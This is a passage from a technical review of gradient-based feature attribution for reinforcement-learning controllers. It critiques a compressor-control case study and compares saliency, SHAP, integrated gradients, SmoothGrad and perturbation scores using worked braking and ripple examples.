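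The standard deviation also depends on when and where it is measured. Statistics gathered early in training come from a poor policy under which the inputs vary widely, while the finished policy may hold the same quantities nearly constant. A controller that regulates pressure well reduces the variation in pressure, which lowers the score of the pressure input even though the controller uses that input to regulate. If the controller above is connected to a smaller tank, where pressure varies by 0.3 bar instead of 0.1 and flow varies as before, the scores become 0.15 for pressure and 0.1 for flow. Pressure now ranks first, although the policy is the same.

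## A worked case from industrial control

Factories use compressed air to drive tools and machines, and compressing it takes a lot of electricity. Bezold and colleagues trained a policy to run the compressors at a tool factory, then examined it with three methods: averaged gradients, SHAP, and sweeps that varied an input and recorded the action. The policy has at most nine inputs, each with a plain physical meaning, so it is a good case for judging how much we can conclude when such methods agree.

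### The plant and the policy

The plant has three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. They feed about 5 cubic metres of tanks and pipes, where the pressure rises whenever the compressors supply more air than the factory uses. The researchers recorded pressure, air flow and power every five seconds for about two weeks. They used these measurements to set up a simulation based on the ideal gas law, and trained the policy entirely inside it.

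The reward is the negative sum of three terms: the cost of electricity, a penalty for pressure above a reference value, and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often. As written, this formula gives the highest reward for leaving every compressor off, so the simulation presumably discourages low pressure in some way the formula leaves out.

The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The network has two layers of 128 neurons and an LSTM. Its inputs are the current pressure, the current level of each compressor, and one or more forecast values of demand, each covering five seconds. Its outputs are setpoints, which lower-level controllers carry out. The researchers trained it in four configurations, named by the number of compressors (C) and forecast values (F).

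| Configuration | Forecast reaches | Inputs | Order by gradient | Order by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1C1F | 5 s | 3 | Pressure, then forecast | Pressure, then forecast |
| 3C1F | 5 s | 5 | Pressure, then forecast | Pressure, then forecast |
| 3C3F | 15 s | 7 | Pressure, then first forecast value | Pressure first, but compressor level 1 above the first forecast value |
| 3C5F | 25 s | 9 | Pressure, then first forecast value | Pressure, then first forecast value |

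On one representative day of recorded demand, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's installed controller. It did so by keeping the average pressure lower, and it stayed within the plant's upper limit of 8 bar.

### What the three methods found

Bezold and colleagues ranked the inputs by their average absolute gradient over 800 randomly generated states. Pressure came first in all four configurations. With a single compressor, it accounted for almost all of the sensitivity, and the forecast scored only slightly higher than the compressor's own level. With three compressors, the first forecast value gained a little but stayed well behind pressure. Later forecast values and the compressor levels scored lower still.

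The SHAP analysis used 1,024 random states to define the base value and another 120 as test cases. It attributed the sum of the policy's outputs to the inputs and ranked them by mean absolute contribution. The order matched the gradient ranking except in 3C3F, where compressor level 1 scored higher than the first forecast value. The gradient ranking had put the forecast above all three compressor levels. SHAP also showed a smaller gap between pressure and the other inputs than the gradient analysis did.

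In the sweeps, the researchers fixed the pressure at 7.9, 8.0, 8.1, 8.2 or 8.3 bar and raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, the policy set a higher air supply as the forecast rose. This response was smooth with one compressor but had sudden jumps with three, which the researchers interpret as further compressors starting up.

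They also computed SHAP values for an agent trained for only five iterations in the 3C3F configuration. Compressor level 1 now ranked first, above pressure and the first forecast value. They describe its high rank as incorrect and conclude that such analyses are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well.

That conclusion confuses whether SHAP described the network correctly with whether the network was a good controller. A barely trained network may really respond most to compressor level 1, in which case SHAP described a bad controller correctly. To show that SHAP was wrong, the researchers would have had to change that input and find that the action hardly moved. The comparison does show that the SHAP ranking depends on what the network has learned, not only on the choice of inputs. It does not show this for the gradient ranking, because the researchers did not compute gradients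 for the early agent.

### What the agreement supports

Gradients and SHAP are not independent measures, so the match between them is weaker evidence than Bezold and colleagues suggest when they call it "robust evidence" that pressure and forecasts govern the policy. For a linear policy with independent inputs, such as the room heater's, a SHAP value is the slope times the input's distance from its average, so the two rankings can differ only because the inputs vary by different amounts. In the 3C1F configuration, plots of SHAP values against pressure and against the first forecast value were close to straight lines, so the two methods could not have differed much on these two inputs.

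The same relationship may explain why pressure had a smaller lead under SHAP. The normalised pressure ran from about −0.3 to 0.3, while the forecast ran from about 0 to 1. If both were spread evenly over their ranges, their average distances from the mean would be about 0.15 and 0.25. A five-to-one ratio in slope would then become a three-to-one ratio in SHAP values.

The disagreement in 3C3F is harder to explain, and there are at least three candidates:

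- Compressor level 1 may have varied more than the forecast in the random states. An input that is off half the time and on half the time is always 0.5 from its mean, twice the forecast's average distance.
- The policy may respond to this level with a sudden step. SHAP counts the whole height of a step, while a gradient registers it only at states that fall on the step itself.
- The two methods may have explained different quantities. SHAP explained the sum of the three setpoints, but the paper does not specify how the gradient calculation combined them.

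The sweeps varied only pressure and the forecast, so they don't show how far compressor level 1 moves the setpoints. Sweeping that input over its range would have shown this directly.

Both rankings also rely on randomly sampled states. A good controller keeps the pressure close to its target, so pressure may vary much less in normal operation than it did in the random sample. Suppose the policy's slope is 3 for pressure and 1 for the forecast, and that in operation the pressure input typically varies by 0.05 and the forecast by 0.5. Pressure then changes the action by 0.15, while the forecast changes it by 0.5, so the forecast accounts for most of the minute-to-minute variation in what the compressors do. The researchers could have collected the states the policy actually visits by replaying their two weeks of recorded demand.

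The LSTM raises a further problem, because random states have no history from which to compute its hidden state. According to the paper's appendix, the policy used an LSTM, but the researchers don't report anywhere in the paper which hidden state they supplied when they computed the gradients. They even call the policy "Markovian", which would mean that its action depends only on the current inputs. If they reset the hidden state to zero each time, as is common, the ranking describes how the policy behaves in the first five seconds after it is switched on.

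An average of slopes can also miss the jumps in the sweeps, where the policy starts another compressor, although this is one of its biggest decisions. A neural network of this kind has a continuous output, so each jump is either a very steep stretch or a threshold applied after the network. Backpropagation through the network misses such a threshold, and it detects a steep stretch only if a sampled state falls on it. If the stretch covers a thousandth of the forecast's range, 800 states drawn uniformly at random from that range have about a 45% chance of all missing it.

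Finally, the researchers never altered an input while the policy was running the plant. They present SHAP values along what they call "closed-loop control trajectories", but in these they varied either demand or pressure in a preset pattern and kept the other inputs fixed. The compressors' output therefore had no effect on the next pressure the policy received.

In a real plant, that feedback can change how much a faulty input affects the policy's actions. Suppose the pressure sensor starts to read 0.1 bar too low. The policy supplies more air until the true pressure has risen by 0.1 bar. The sensor then shows its original value again, and the policy goes back to matching demand. The immediate change in the action may be large, as the gradient predicts, but the lasting change is close to zero, and the tank stays at the wrong pressure. A test that keeps an intervention in place while the policy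 acts would show what a faulty input does to the plant.

### Which conclusions survive

The main finding holds in a narrower form. Over the random states, and with whatever hidden state the researchers used, the policy's setpoints were more sensitive to pressure than to any other input. This was true for four separately configured policies and two scoring methods. The sweeps also show that the policy responds to demand in a physically sensible direction. They are better evidence for this than either ranking because they show the response itself over a wide range of values. SHAP values for nine combinations of low, nominal and high pressure with low, medium and high demand were consistent with these results, with low pressure pushing the setpoints up and high pressure pushing them down.

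The claim that the policy anticipates demand is weaker than it looks. Current demand is not among the inputs, so the first forecast value, which covers the next five seconds, is the closest substitute. A controller with no foresight would also respond to that value, to match supply to consumption. A strong response to the later values in 3C3F and 3C5F, which reach up to 25 seconds ahead, would be better evidence of anticipation, but those values scored low. The simulation also supplied future consumption values directly, whereas a real plant would have to predict them. The researchers leave forecast uncertainty to future work.

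Bezold and colleagues are more careful about the compressor levels. They suggest that these scored low because lower-level controllers handle the machines' actual state. But they add that a low score does not make an input unimportant, and that the levels might matter more if switching were costlier or the compressors differed more. The result in 3C3F justifies this caution.

The researchers conclude that the policy is "operationally safe" and suitable for use in real plants, but an input ranking cannot show that a controller stays within its pressure limits. The direct evidence for that, like the 4% saving, comes from the representative day. The researchers say that a fuller evaluation over many days was outside the scope of their work.

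### Other rankings of named inputs

A similar case from air traffic control has a more basic flaw. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a Q-learning agent to steer one aircraft across a 40-by-40 nautical mile square of airspace with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. The network had six inputs: the aircraft's two coordinates, its distance to the target, its heading, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. They differentiated the highest Q-value with respect to each input along one sample flight. The gradients were largest for the zone's coordinates while the aircraft was passing the zone, and for the distance to the target afterwards. They interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

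But the zone's centre is always at (20, 20) in their description. If it never moved during training, the gradients for its coordinates have no clear meaning. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant. For an input that is always 20, a weight of 1 with a constant of 0 has the same effect as a weight of 0 with a constant of 20, but the slope with respect to that input is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Training on a fixed zone cannot determine which is right. The agent can learn to avoid the middle of the map from the aircraft's own position, without using the zone's coordinates.

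*Toward Understanding Key Estimation in Learning Robust Humanoid Locomotion* (2024) presents a similar ranking for a walking robot. The policy controls a 1.4-metre humanoid and estimates quantities that the robot's sensors do not measure directly. The paper ranks these estimates by their influence on the action. The body's linear velocity received 0.845 of the total importance on average, while the body's height had little influence.

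Yu and colleagues' study of a four-legged robot is still the most useful comparison for the compressor study, because they tested their ranking by retraining. Policies given only the top-ranked inputs reached 94.7% of the full policies' performance in balance recovery, 99.1% in trotting and 93.7% in bounding. With only the low-ranked inputs, forward speed fell to 11.7% of the full policies' speed in trotting and 5.9% in bounding. In balance recovery, however, a policy with only low-ranked inputs could do about as well as the others, but training succeeded much less often.

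This test could have contradicted the ranking, so its result is stronger evidence than agreement between two formulas applied to the same network. However, the policies with top-ranked inputs began training from selected poses, while the full policies began from random ones, so easier training may explain part of the good performance of the policies with top-ranked inputs. The ranking also left out a clock signal that gives the trotting and bounding policies their current position in each stride. When Yu and colleagues included it, it accounted for 28% of the total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any group of sensors.

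Researchers now also use gradients to explain the large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) scored image regions, instruction words and eight numbers describing the robot's own state. They scored each of the eight numbers by multiplying its value by its gradient and setting negative results to zero. They differentiated the squared size of the model's action outputs, so an input that changes the direction of a movement but not its size can score zero.

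Agrawal and colleagues tested the image scores, which combine gradients with the model's internal attention weights, while the robot was acting. In a set of 50 simulated tasks, they hid the highest-scoring 10% of the image at each replanning step and let the robot carry out the resulting actions. It succeeded in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 65.8% when they hid a random 10%, so the method found regions that the model needed. On a second set of tasks the gap was smaller, at 59.5% against 84.5%, and hiding the regions ranked highest by a simpler score based only on attention lowered success further, to 41.5%. They did not run this test on the eight state numbers, so the ranking of those inputs remains unchecked.

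### Gradients as a diagnostic

Other recent work uses the same derivatives to compare policies instead of ranking their inputs. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026) studied why some game-playing networks benefit from sharper images. For the space shooter Starpilot, they took the gradient of the log-probability of an action with respect to each pixel, scaled it from 0 to 1, and measured the share of pixels with values below 0.1. As the image grew from 64 to 112 pixels across, this share rose from about 0.72 to 0.82 in Impoola, a network that averages its visual features over the whole image. The remaining gradient was concentrated on the player's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. In the older Impala network, which keeps a separate value for each position, the share barely changed on unfamiliar levels.

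This measure could rise partly because an object's outline takes up a smaller share of a sharper image. Impala serves as a control because it uses the same convolutional layers, and it shows no such rise. However, the comparison covers five episodes of one game, and nobody hid the highlighted pixels to see whether the policy needed them.

Zhao and colleagues used gradients to evaluate STAR, a modification that carries information about objects into the later layers of a robot model. In all five groups of tasks they tried, STAR raised the share of the total image gradient that fell on the object the robot had to handle. As a check, they masked the object and measured the relative change in a late layer's activity, which was 0.056 without STAR and 0.087 with it. Masking an equal area elsewhere had a smaller effect both with and without STAR, so damage to the image alone did not explain the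 change. The masking test did not measure changes in the robot's movements.

In flight control, individual derivatives have a direct engineering meaning. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) tracks the slope of a policy's command with respect to the error it is meant to correct. This slope is the local feedback gain, which an engineer would set by hand in a conventional controller. In the paper's simulations, higher gains went with more accurate tracking. The derivative is the right measure here because the aim is to find how strongly the controller reacts to a small error.

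A study of walking robots shows what averaging over all states can hide. Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Phase*, worked with the full Jacobian, which has one row for each action and one column for each input. They averaged it over many states and computed its effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs move the actions. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the averaged matrix, which measure how strongly it responds in each independent direction, then

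$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Bigr).$$

Four equal singular values and no others give an effective rank of 4, while a single dominant one gives a rank close to 1.

Tommaselli and colleagues compared a plain network with one called SimBa, which adds normalisation and shortcut connections between layers. Averaged over all states, the two had almost the same effective rank, 9.85 for the plain network and 9.77 for SimBa. The researchers then separated states with most of the robot's feet in the air from those with most on the ground. SimBa's effective rank was 1.36 higher with the feet in the air, compared with a difference of 0.11 in the plain network. SimBa policies also had about half as much joint jitter in simulation and moved more smoothly on a physical robot, but the study does not establish that the difference in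 rank was the cause.

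## When the average slope misstates a feature's effect

A slope describes the response to a very small change, but the changes that matter in operation are often large. If a policy depends on a feature through a threshold, the slope is close to zero in almost every state, even though crossing the threshold may reverse the action. Slopes can also overstate a feature's effect, because a feature can have steep slopes everywhere and still hardly move the action.

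### A brake with a sharp threshold

Take a car controller whose only input is the gap $D$ to the vehicle ahead, in metres. It sets the acceleration by

$$a = e \tanh\bigl(k\,(D-d)\bigr).$$

Here $e$ is the strongest acceleration or braking available, $d$ is the gap at which the controller switches from one to the other, and $k$ sets how sharp the switch is. With $d$ = 50 m and $k$ = 50 per metre, the car accelerates almost fully at a gap of 50.05 m and brakes almost fully at 49.95 m.

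Suppose the analyst draws gaps uniformly at random between 0 and 100 m. The action rises by $2e$ over that range, so the true average slope is $2e/100 = 0.02e$ per metre. About three quarters of the rise happens in a zone 0.04 m wide around the threshold. A sample of 800 states, the number Bezold and colleagues used, contains on average 0.32 states from this zone, and about 73% of such samples contain none.

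The estimated average is therefore usually much too low. In about 40% of samples it is below $0.001e$, a twentieth of the true value, so the only input the controller uses appears to have almost no influence. Occasionally the estimate is much too high, because a single state exactly at the threshold adds $50e/800 = 0.0625e$, three times the true average. The errors cancel over many repetitions, but most analysts compute a ranking only once. With 800 states the standard error is 1.4 times the true value, and reducing it to a tenth of the true value would take about 167,000 states.

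In this controller every other input has a slope of exactly zero, so the gap would still rank first. A neural network that had learned the same rule would probably have small leftover slopes for inputs the rule does not use. Any input with an average leftover slope above $0.001e$ would then outrank the gap in about 40% of samples. Resampling the same 800 states would not reveal the error, because if the original sample misses the steep zone, so does every resample. The error is visible in the actions, since about half the states produce full acceleration and half produce full braking, so some input must be responsible.

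The average slope also depends heavily on how often the car encounters each gap. If it crawls in a queue with the gap spread evenly over the metre around $d$, the true average slope is $2e$ per metre, 100 times the earlier value. If the gap always stays above 60 m, the average is practically zero, although a sudden drop to 40 m would still make the car brake as hard as it can.

### Saturated outputs

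The braking controller is an extreme case of saturation, where an output has reached its limit and small changes in the input no longer move it. Squashing multiplies every slope by $1-a^2$, which is 0.19 when the action is at 90% of its limit and 0.02 at 99%. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) points out that some tasks, such as emergency braking, reward actions at the limit.

Trained policies can spend much of their time where the squashing function is nearly flat. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) examined a policy trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous actions that draws a random number and squashes it with a hyperbolic tangent. It found that 46.4% of the numbers drawn fell where the tangent's slope is below 0.05, meaning the action was beyond 97% of its limit. These draws include random exploration noise, so the share may differ for the policy's deterministic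 output. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021) found that learned controllers often jump between extremes on standard benchmarks that do not penalise large actions. Policies restricted to the extreme actions could solve several of these benchmarks almost optimally.

A controller can therefore be very active even when its slope is near zero. In the flight-control simulations in *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control*, the slope of the squashing function fell to 0.001 or less for stretches of time. Saturated networks like these reacted aggressively to small tracking errors.

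Differentiating the number before it is squashed works for the braking controller. That number is $k(D-d)$, whose slope is 50 in every state, so even one sampled state would give the right answer. But this slope also counts changes that never reach the motor. Suppose a policy computes $a = \tanh(10x + 3y)$, where $x$ is always 1 or −1 and $y$ lies between −1 and 1. The slope before squashing is 3 for $y$, yet moving $y$ across its whole range changes the action by less than 0.000002.

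Policies that choose from a list of actions saturate in the same way when they are nearly certain. In the earlier example with two actions, the policy goes left with a probability of 98% at $x = 2$, and the slope of that probability is 0.035. Extrapolating this slope to $x = -2$ predicts a drop of 0.14, but the actual drop is 0.96, and the policy almost always goes right there.

The log-probability of the favoured action flattens almost as much as the probability itself. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifiers with missing inputs, differentiates the logit to avoid this flattening. For a policy, the difference between two logits is the safer choice.

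Even logits can flatten, because saturation also occurs inside the network. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) gradually brightened thirty random photographs from black to normal and recorded an image classifier's score for the top class. The score levelled off for every photograph, usually at about 20% of normal brightness. The logits and the activity of the intermediate layers also levelled off. They hypothesise that the slope for an important feature shrinks once the network has learned that feature well. If the same happens in policies, gradient saliency may be least reliable for the inputs a policy has learned to use best.

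They also tested whether the classification depended on the pixels where the remaining gradient was large. In a photograph that the classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.994, most of these pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score slightly, to 0.997, so the classification did not need the pixels there.

### Switches and interactions

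A realistic braking rule would also depend on speed. The switching gap could be $d = v^2/10$, the stopping distance at a deceleration of 5 m/s², with the speed $v$ in metres per second. At a gap of 30 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s accelerates fully, because its switching gap is 10 m. At 20 m/s the switching gap is 40 m, so the car brakes fully. The slope with respect to speed is practically zero at both speeds, although increasing the speed from 10 to 20 m/s reverses the action.

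At a gap of 60 m, the same increase in speed has no effect. The effect of speed depends on the gap, which statisticians call an interaction. A ranking gives each feature a single number, so it cannot show that speed matters at 30 m but not at 60 m.

Two sensors that back each other up interact in another way. Suppose a robot slows down according to the smaller of two distance readings, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and the readings are 1 m and 3 m. The slope is 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second, even though the second would determine the speed if its reading fell to 0.5 m. At any single state, the gradient is nonzero only for the sensor with the lower reading. Averaged over states in which each sensor is lower half the time, both score 0.5, which is sensible.

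Some systems contain a switch outside the network. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies*, used one policy to swing a pendulum upright on a moving cart and another to keep it balanced. Separate software chose between them based on the state of the cart and pendulum. The gradient of the active network leaves out the effect of the pendulum's angle on that choice. More samples would not help, because even an exact average of slopes omits a discontinuous jump in the output.

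Their first swing-up policy also shows how much a policy's output can change between two states. The motor accepted between −10 and 10 volts, and the policy was once recorded going from −6.5 to 9.1 volts in 0.02 seconds. Such reversals made the wheel slip, and it broke about two seconds into the run.

### What the mean absolute slope adds up

The braking controller has the same true average slope as a controller that changes smoothly from full braking at 0 m to full acceleration at 100 m. This follows from a general identity. If one feature is spread evenly from $l$ to $h$ while the others stay fixed, and the action has no true jumps, then

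$$\frac{1}{h-l}\int_l^h \left|\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_j}\right| ds_j \;=\; \frac{\text{total variation}}{h-l}.$$

The total variation is the whole distance the action moves, up and down, as the feature crosses its range once. A sharp step of height $2e$ and a gentle ramp of the same height have the same total variation.

Since movements up and down both count, a small oscillation can get a large score. On the range from 0 to 1, the ripple $0.01\sin(1000x)$ goes through about 159 cycles. Each cycle moves the action up and down by 0.02, so the total variation is about 6.4. The straight line $x$ has a total variation of 1. The ripple therefore scores more than six times as high as the line, although it moves the action by at most 0.02 and the line moves it by 1.

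Slopes in real networks can also vary over tiny distances. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved an image a tiny distance in a random direction. The first and last versions looked identical to a person, and the classifier labelled every version correctly, but the partial derivatives for a single pixel changed significantly along the way. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from such local variations, which they call "essentially meaningless". A network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, has kinks where its slope changes abruptly, and ordinary training does nothing to keep the slopes smooth.

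Those observations come from a large image network, so it is an open question whether policies with few inputs fluctuate as much. *Global Activity Scores* (2025) reports a similar problem in its numerical tests. When the function was noisy or highly variable, derivative-based measures identified the influential inputs less reliably than the paper's own scores did.

### A guarantee from squared slopes

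The mean squared slope has a proven meaning, because it limits a feature's total share of the variance in the action. Sobol’ and Kucherenko (2009), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices*, proved the bound given earlier for normally distributed inputs and a similar one for independent inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1. With $\nu_j$ for the mean squared slope and $V$ again for the variance of the action, the second bound is

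$$S_j^{\text{tot}} \le \frac{\nu_j}{\pi^2 V}, \qquad \nu_j = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s_j}\right)^{2}\right].$$

A range of width $h-l$ multiplies the right-hand side by $(h-l)^2$, and Kucherenko and Iooss list constants for several other distributions.

The proof splits the action into a part that depends on feature $j$ and a part that does not. With the other features fixed, the first part averages to zero over the range of feature $j$. A function that averages to zero can be large only if its slope is large somewhere. A classical inequality bounds its mean square by $1/\pi^2$ times the mean square of its derivative. Averaging over the other features then gives the result.

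Like the bound for normal inputs, this one can rule a feature out, but it doesn't determine the order of the rest, because it can be close to the true share for one feature and far above it for another. For a linear function with uniform inputs, the bound is 22% too high for every input, so the order is right. For the ripple, it is useless. If a policy computes $x + 0.01\sin(1000y)$, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1, $y$ accounts for 0.06% of the variance, but its bound is about 6,100%, while the bound for $x$ is about 120%.

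Sobol’ and Kucherenko constructed a less extreme counterexample with four inputs:

$$f = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\left(x_i - \tfrac12\right) + 50\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right)^5 .$$

The table lists their results and adds the mean absolute slopes, which follow from the same formula.

| Feature | True share of variance | Upper bound | Mean squared slope | Mean absolute slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
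| $x_1$ | 0.289 | 0.354 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| $x_2$ | 0.289 | 0.938 | 3.26 | 1.40 |
| $x_3$ and $x_4$, each | 0.237 | 0.288 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two features are equally important, but mean squared slope makes $x_2$ seem to outweigh the other three together. This happens because the fifth power is nearly flat in the middle of the range and steep at the ends. Mean absolute slope also overstates the importance of $x_2$, but by less.

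The bounds are more reliable for many other functions. Sobol’ and Kucherenko tested a smooth function with fifteen normally distributed inputs and found bounds between 1.00 and 1.26 times the true shares. For another standard test function, with eight inputs, Kucherenko and Iooss report bounds that were too high by the same factor, almost five, for every input, so the order was correct.

The guarantee does not carry over directly to the mean absolute slope, the score in the usual saliency ranking. Suppose a policy computes $10gx + 0.2y$, where $x$ and $y$ are uniform between 0 and 1, and $g$ is 1 in 1% of states and 0 in the rest. The mean absolute slope is 0.1 for $x$ and 0.2 for $y$, so $y$ ranks first. But $x$ accounts for 25 times as much variance as $y$, because its effect is large when $g$ is 1. The mean squared slopes, 1 for $x$ and 0.04 for $y$, have the same 25-to-1 ratio.

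Sobol’ and Kucherenko do link the two averages. If no slope exceeds $C$ in absolute value, the mean squared slope is at most $C$ times the mean absolute slope, so a small mean absolute slope also implies a small share. But the analyst has to know $C$. In the braking controller, $C$ is $50e$, and the slope reaches it at a point that most samples miss.

The same difficulty affects estimates of the squared slope, because the theorem uses the true average, which an analyst can only estimate from a sample. In about a third of samples of 800 states, the estimated upper bound for the gap's share of the variance is below 5%, even though the true share is 100%. A small estimate is therefore convincing only if the policy has no narrow steps. The theorem also assumes that the inputs are independent, which is rarely true of readings in a working plant.

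### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method Yu and colleagues used on their four-legged robot, replaces the slope at one state with the average slope along a path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, motivate it with the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient attributes no effect to $x$, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

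Their method starts from a baseline $s'$, a reference state that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual state $s$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(s) = (s_j - s'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \pi\bigl(s' + \alpha (s-s')\bigr)}{\partial s_j}\,d\alpha .$$

The features' scores add up to $\pi(s) - \pi(s')$, a property called completeness. In the example, $x$ gets a score of 1 with a baseline of 0. To rank the features, the analyst averages each feature's absolute score over many states.

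In practice, a sum over evenly spaced steps approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value, while a very non-linear translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up as they should, and adding steps if they do not. For 800 states, 20 to 300 steps means 16,000 to 240,000 gradient computations.

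The braking controller shows why this check matters. Suppose the baseline gap is 100 m and the current gap is 30 m. The exact score is $-2e$, the full change from accelerating to braking. But 300 steps over those 70 m are about 23 cm apart, so they will probably all miss the steep zone and give a score near zero. The check reveals the error, and correcting it takes about 2,200 steps.

A harder problem is the choice of baseline. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture, on which a classifier's score is near zero. A controller rarely has such an obvious reference. Take the room heater again, on the cold evening when it is 19 degrees indoors and 5 outdoors and the heater draws 2 kW. Its rule is linear, so each score is the slope times the distance from the baseline:

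| Baseline (indoors, outdoors) | Score for indoor temperature | Score for outdoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 degrees, the averages | 0.5 kW | 0.5 kW |
| 0 and 0 degrees | −9.5 kW | −0.5 kW |
| 21 and 15 degrees, heater off | 1 kW | 1 kW |
| 19 and 25 degrees, heater off | 0 kW | 2 kW |

The last two rows both use a baseline with zero output but give the features different scores, so requiring zero output is not enough to choose a baseline. The last row also shows that a feature gets no credit when it equals its baseline value. A pressure that the controller holds at its average would therefore score close to zero against an average baseline.

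*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists zero, the average input and random draws from the training data among the common baselines. Averaging over random draws avoids relying on one arbitrary state but multiplies the computation by the number of draws. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and they prove four corrected versions. These results justify the formula for a given baseline but do not show which baseline to choose.

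The choice of path can also cause problems. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) compared gradients at different points along the path for an image classifier. Gradients from stretches where the logit changed rapidly highlighted the relevant parts of the image well, but those from flat stretches did so poorly, and the ordinary method counts both equally. *IG2* (2024) tries to avoid flat stretches by building both the path and the baseline from gradients. In its example of a function that returns the larger of two inputs, the straight path gives the smaller input no credit, while the new path and baseline give it some.

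When inputs interact, attribution methods can disagree even if they use the same baseline. Suppose the robot that slows down according to the smaller of two readings has sensor readings of 1 m and 3 m, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the sensor that reads 1 m, while a Shapley attribution splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who analyze this function, call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

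### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues took a simpler approach to fluctuating slopes. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the gradients:

$$\hat g_j(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial \pi(s+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial s_j}, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Smilkov et al. found that SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an input, worked well for images with noise of 10 to 20% of the input's range, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The method requires $n$ gradients per state, where $n$ is the number of copies, so 800 states with 50 copies each require 40,000 gradients.

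To rank inputs with SmoothGrad, the analyst has to average the slopes over the noisy copies before taking the absolute value. Taking absolute values first would leave the ripple's score at 6.4. Averaging first lets positive and negative slopes partly cancel, but with 50 copies the ripple still scores about 0.8, against 1 for the straight line. With 20 copies it scores about 1.3 and still ranks first. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 20 copies when they applied SmoothGrad to game-playing agents. They sensibly reproduced their main results with several methods, including SmoothGrad.

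For the braking controller, SmoothGrad helps mainly because it samples more points. The standard error falls from 144% to about 21% of the true value, roughly what the plain gradient would achieve with 40,000 states. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 m also pushes about 8% of the gaps outside their possible range of 0 to 100 m. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad images to such out-of-range values.

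There is little evidence that smoothing makes an explanation more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with. Their smoothed maps of 200 random images were more coherent than plain gradient maps, but a more coherent map can still misrepresent what the network computes. They also acknowledge that smoothing may improve the maps for reasons other than removing meaningless fluctuations.

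### Changing the input by a realistic amount

The most direct remedy is to change the feature by an amount that could occur in operation and record how far the action moves:

$$F_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\pi(s_i + \delta_j\,\mathbf{e}_j) - \pi(s_i)\bigr| .$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the size of the step for feature $j$, and $\mathbf{e}_j$ indicates that only this feature changes. In the braking example, a step of 10 m crosses the threshold from a tenth of all starting points and changes the action by $2e$ each time, so the score is $0.2e$. About 80 of the 800 states contribute instead of fewer than one, and the standard error falls to 11%. The ripple scores at most 0.013 on average for any step size, while a step of 0.1 changes the straight line's output by 0.1.

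A variant replaces the feature with a fresh random value from its range. If $s^{(j)}$ is the resulting copy of $s$ and the inputs are independent, then

$$S_j^{\text{tot}} = \frac{1}{2V}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(\pi(s)-\pi(s^{(j)})\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

This formula, which Sobol' and Kucherenko use in proving one of their bounds, gives the share of variance itself and works for policies with true jumps. The brackets contain the same squared difference that Greydanus and colleagues computed for blurred patches of a game screen.

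Both versions need $N(d+1)$ runs of the policy, which takes a lot of computation for images but little for a short list of named inputs. For the largest compressor policy, which has nine inputs, 800 states would take 8,000 runs. The next table compares the methods on the two test functions.

| Method, with 800 states | Cost for nine inputs, in policy runs | Standard error for the gap in the braking example | Ripple's score relative to the line's |
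|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute slope | up to 4,800 | 144% | 6.4 |
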